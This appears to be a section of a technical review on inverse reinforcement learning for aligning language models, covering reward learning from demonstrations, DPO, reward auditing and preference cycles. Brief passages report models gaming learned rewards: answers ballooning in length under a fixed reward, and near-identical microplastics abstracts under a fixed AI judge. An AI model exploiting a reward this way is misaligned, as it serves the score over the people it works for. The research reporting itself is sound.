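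In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast the demonstrations directly with the model's answers, but keep updating the reward. In each round, the current language model answers the prompts, and a reward model learns to score every demonstration above the language model's answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the new reward. The reward stops changing once the demonstrations and the language model's answers affect it equally on average. This condition is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

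They started with a conversational model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on example conversations. The table gives results after two rounds. SPIN, an earlier method, also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers but doesn't use a separate reward model.

| Test | Starting model | SPIN | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests | 60.0% | 59.8% | 62.8% |
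| Conversation, marked out of 10 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Reward model picks the better of two answers | 55.9% | 38.9% | 69.8% |
| The same, for safety questions only | 62.2% | 52.0% | 48.9% |

SPIN had scored higher for conversation after its first round (6.2), so the table understates its best performance. The learned reward still did better overall, except on safety, where it ended up no better than chance. A reward model may learn very little about refusing dangerous requests from conversations that rarely include them.

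Zeng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are more useful than conventional wisdom suggests. Their method did get more out of the demonstrations than copying did, but their summarisation experiment supports this conclusion less well. A model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and its win rate against the demonstrator, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 24% to 33%. But the demonstrator was a model with 6.9 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on human comparisons. The experiment needed no new comparisons because the demonstrations already reflected that training.

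The method would probably have reached its limit much sooner with the posters' own summaries. It assumes that every demonstration is better than the model's answer, so it makes sense while the demonstrator is clearly better than the model. In the 2020 study, labellers would have agreed with that assumption 57% of the time for the copying model, but only 39% of the time for the small model trained on comparisons. Further training with this method would have pushed the small model back towards summaries that readers liked less.

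### Why a detour through a reward can help

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, explains that this kind of IRL has the same objective as supervised fine-tuning, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward. This constraint may rule out nothing, because any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Similarly, a reward equal to the logarithm of a commuter's choice frequencies can explain any pattern of train journeys.

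Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons. If the reward model can express exactly the rewards that correspond to the available policies, and training finds the true optimum, then learning a reward first gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. Learning a reward first cannot add information about what people want, because the reward model that scores the language model's new answers was trained on the same comparisons. They also prove that one version of SPIN makes, on average, the same updates as supervised fine-tuning.

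In practice, training a separate reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues started with a model that had learned to copy human summaries and ran DPO directly on human comparisons. In a second version, the same starting model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the best and worst. DPO then used those pairs instead. The second version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second version added almost nothing, so the quantity of new summaries does not seem to explain the gain.

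Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. They compare this to a maze, where a few successful routes can teach a learner that it is good to reach the exit without walking through walls. To learn the policy directly, the learner needs to know which way to turn at every junction. Training tends to find simple reward models first, and reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are best for simple rewards. This is the old argument for IRL that a reward can be a shorter description of a task than a policy.

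If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the detour gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve, but the overlap test did leave room, since further direct training raised the score slightly. I find the explanation convincing for summaries, though two special cases are not much evidence about other kinds of writing. Swamy and colleagues also expect the advantage to disappear with enough data, since the examples would then show what to do at every point.

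### Newer experiments and their judges

Training on a learned reward seems to work best after supervised fine-tuning. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used 4,000 demonstration answers written for adults or for children. They inferred a reward from eight features of each answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model beat the original model 79.0% of the time. Training only on the inferred reward gave 72.1%, and doing both gave 85.8%.

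With so few features, the researchers could see what went wrong when they stopped updating the reward. The reward favoured longer answers, and the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The reward came to score the model's answers above the demonstrations, while the model's win rate fell to 58.1%. Regular updates kept the answers to about 650 tokens.

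Bou and colleagues trained a second language model to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and used that probability as the first model's only reward. The table compares this method with training the model to copy the reference answers and with using rewards from a program that checks its answers.

| Task | Copying | Learned judge | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
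| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The reference answers contained no working, so they gave a model no method to copy, whereas a model rewarded for its final answer can develop one. In the chemistry task, copying worked much better, perhaps because step-by-step reasoning matters less there. In the first two tasks, the model needed longer training with the learned judge than with the checking program. In chemistry it improved faster with the judge, possibly because the judge could score some wrong answers above others. The best results came from judges much larger than the model they were training.

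Bou and colleagues also applied the method to writing by human scientists. The model had to write the abstract of a real grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. Experts who had a biomedical PhD, or were working towards one, saw the real abstract beside a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before this training and between 21% and 37% for leading commercial models. Five AI judges chose wrongly less often, 35% of the time.

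A rate near 50% means that the experts could not tell the two abstracts apart, which is all that a method based on resemblance aims for. They did not say which abstract was better. An abstract can resemble real ones without being what a reader wants. Real abstracts often describe preliminary findings, so the trained model learned to describe some too, but it had only a title to work from and had to invent them.

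| Study | Who wrote the demonstrations | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit posters | Paid labellers |
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and public reward models |
| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | A model trained on human comparisons | GPT-4o and a reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1, in the main test | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
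| Bou and colleagues, grant abstracts | Scientists | Biomedical experts and five AI models |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the language model write its own demonstrations, which are refusals of seven kinds of harmful request. AI demonstrators are cheap, consistent and suitable for testing whether an algorithm can extract a reward. But most of these experiments cannot show how well IRL would work with demonstrations from hurried or careless human writers.

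### Reading the reward of a trained model

An auditor might want to know what a finished model's training rewarded. *IR³* (2026) tries to recover this by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Suppose that before training, a model gives a blunt answer 50% of the time, a polite one 40% and a flattering one 10%. After training, it gives them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. With β = 1, an auditor can infer that the reward for flattery is 2.3 points higher than for bluntness. In practice, nobody can list every possible answer. *IR³* therefore mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier version, and trains a reward model to pick out the trained model's answer. The unknown probabilities cancel in this calculation.

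The paper acknowledges that many rewards can still lead to the same policy. If the reward applies to whole answers, the formula leaves only β and one constant per prompt unknown, and neither affects which answer to a prompt ranks higher. If each token has its own reward, potential shaping can also move reward from one part of an answer to another. *Learning from Failures* (2025) claims "provable identifiability gains" from giving failures a special role in learning the reward, but even if this rules out some rewards, several may remain.

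I worry more about the formula's assumptions than its constants. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the auditor cannot recover the reward for answers that neither version ever gives. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the auditor would learn only what the training process rewarded. If labellers had favoured flattery by mistake, the recovered reward would also be higher for flattering answers.

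### Problems that comparisons share with demonstrations

Comparisons are also behaviour, and the usual formula for learning a reward from them treats labellers' mistakes as random. If labellers consistently prefer long answers because they look thorough, the reward model learns to reward length, and it can exaggerate the bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

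The formula also assumes that everyone shares one reward. Suppose three readers rank a thorough summary, a short one and a funny one. The first ranks them thorough, short, funny; the second short, funny, thorough; and the third funny, thorough, short. By two votes to one, thorough beats short, short beats funny and funny beats thorough. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model fitted to the votes would give all three summaries the same score, as if the readers had no preference, although each has a firm one. Swamy and colleagues warn that such cycles often arise when developers pool the judgements of different people.

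A learned reward can also fail when a model is trained too hard to maximise it, whatever data the reward was learned from. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers harder against a fixed reward model, summary quality rose and then fell, until higher scores went with summaries that labellers liked less. Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure with a fixed AI judge that they had told to expect biomedical abstracts. The trained model's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of its 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.
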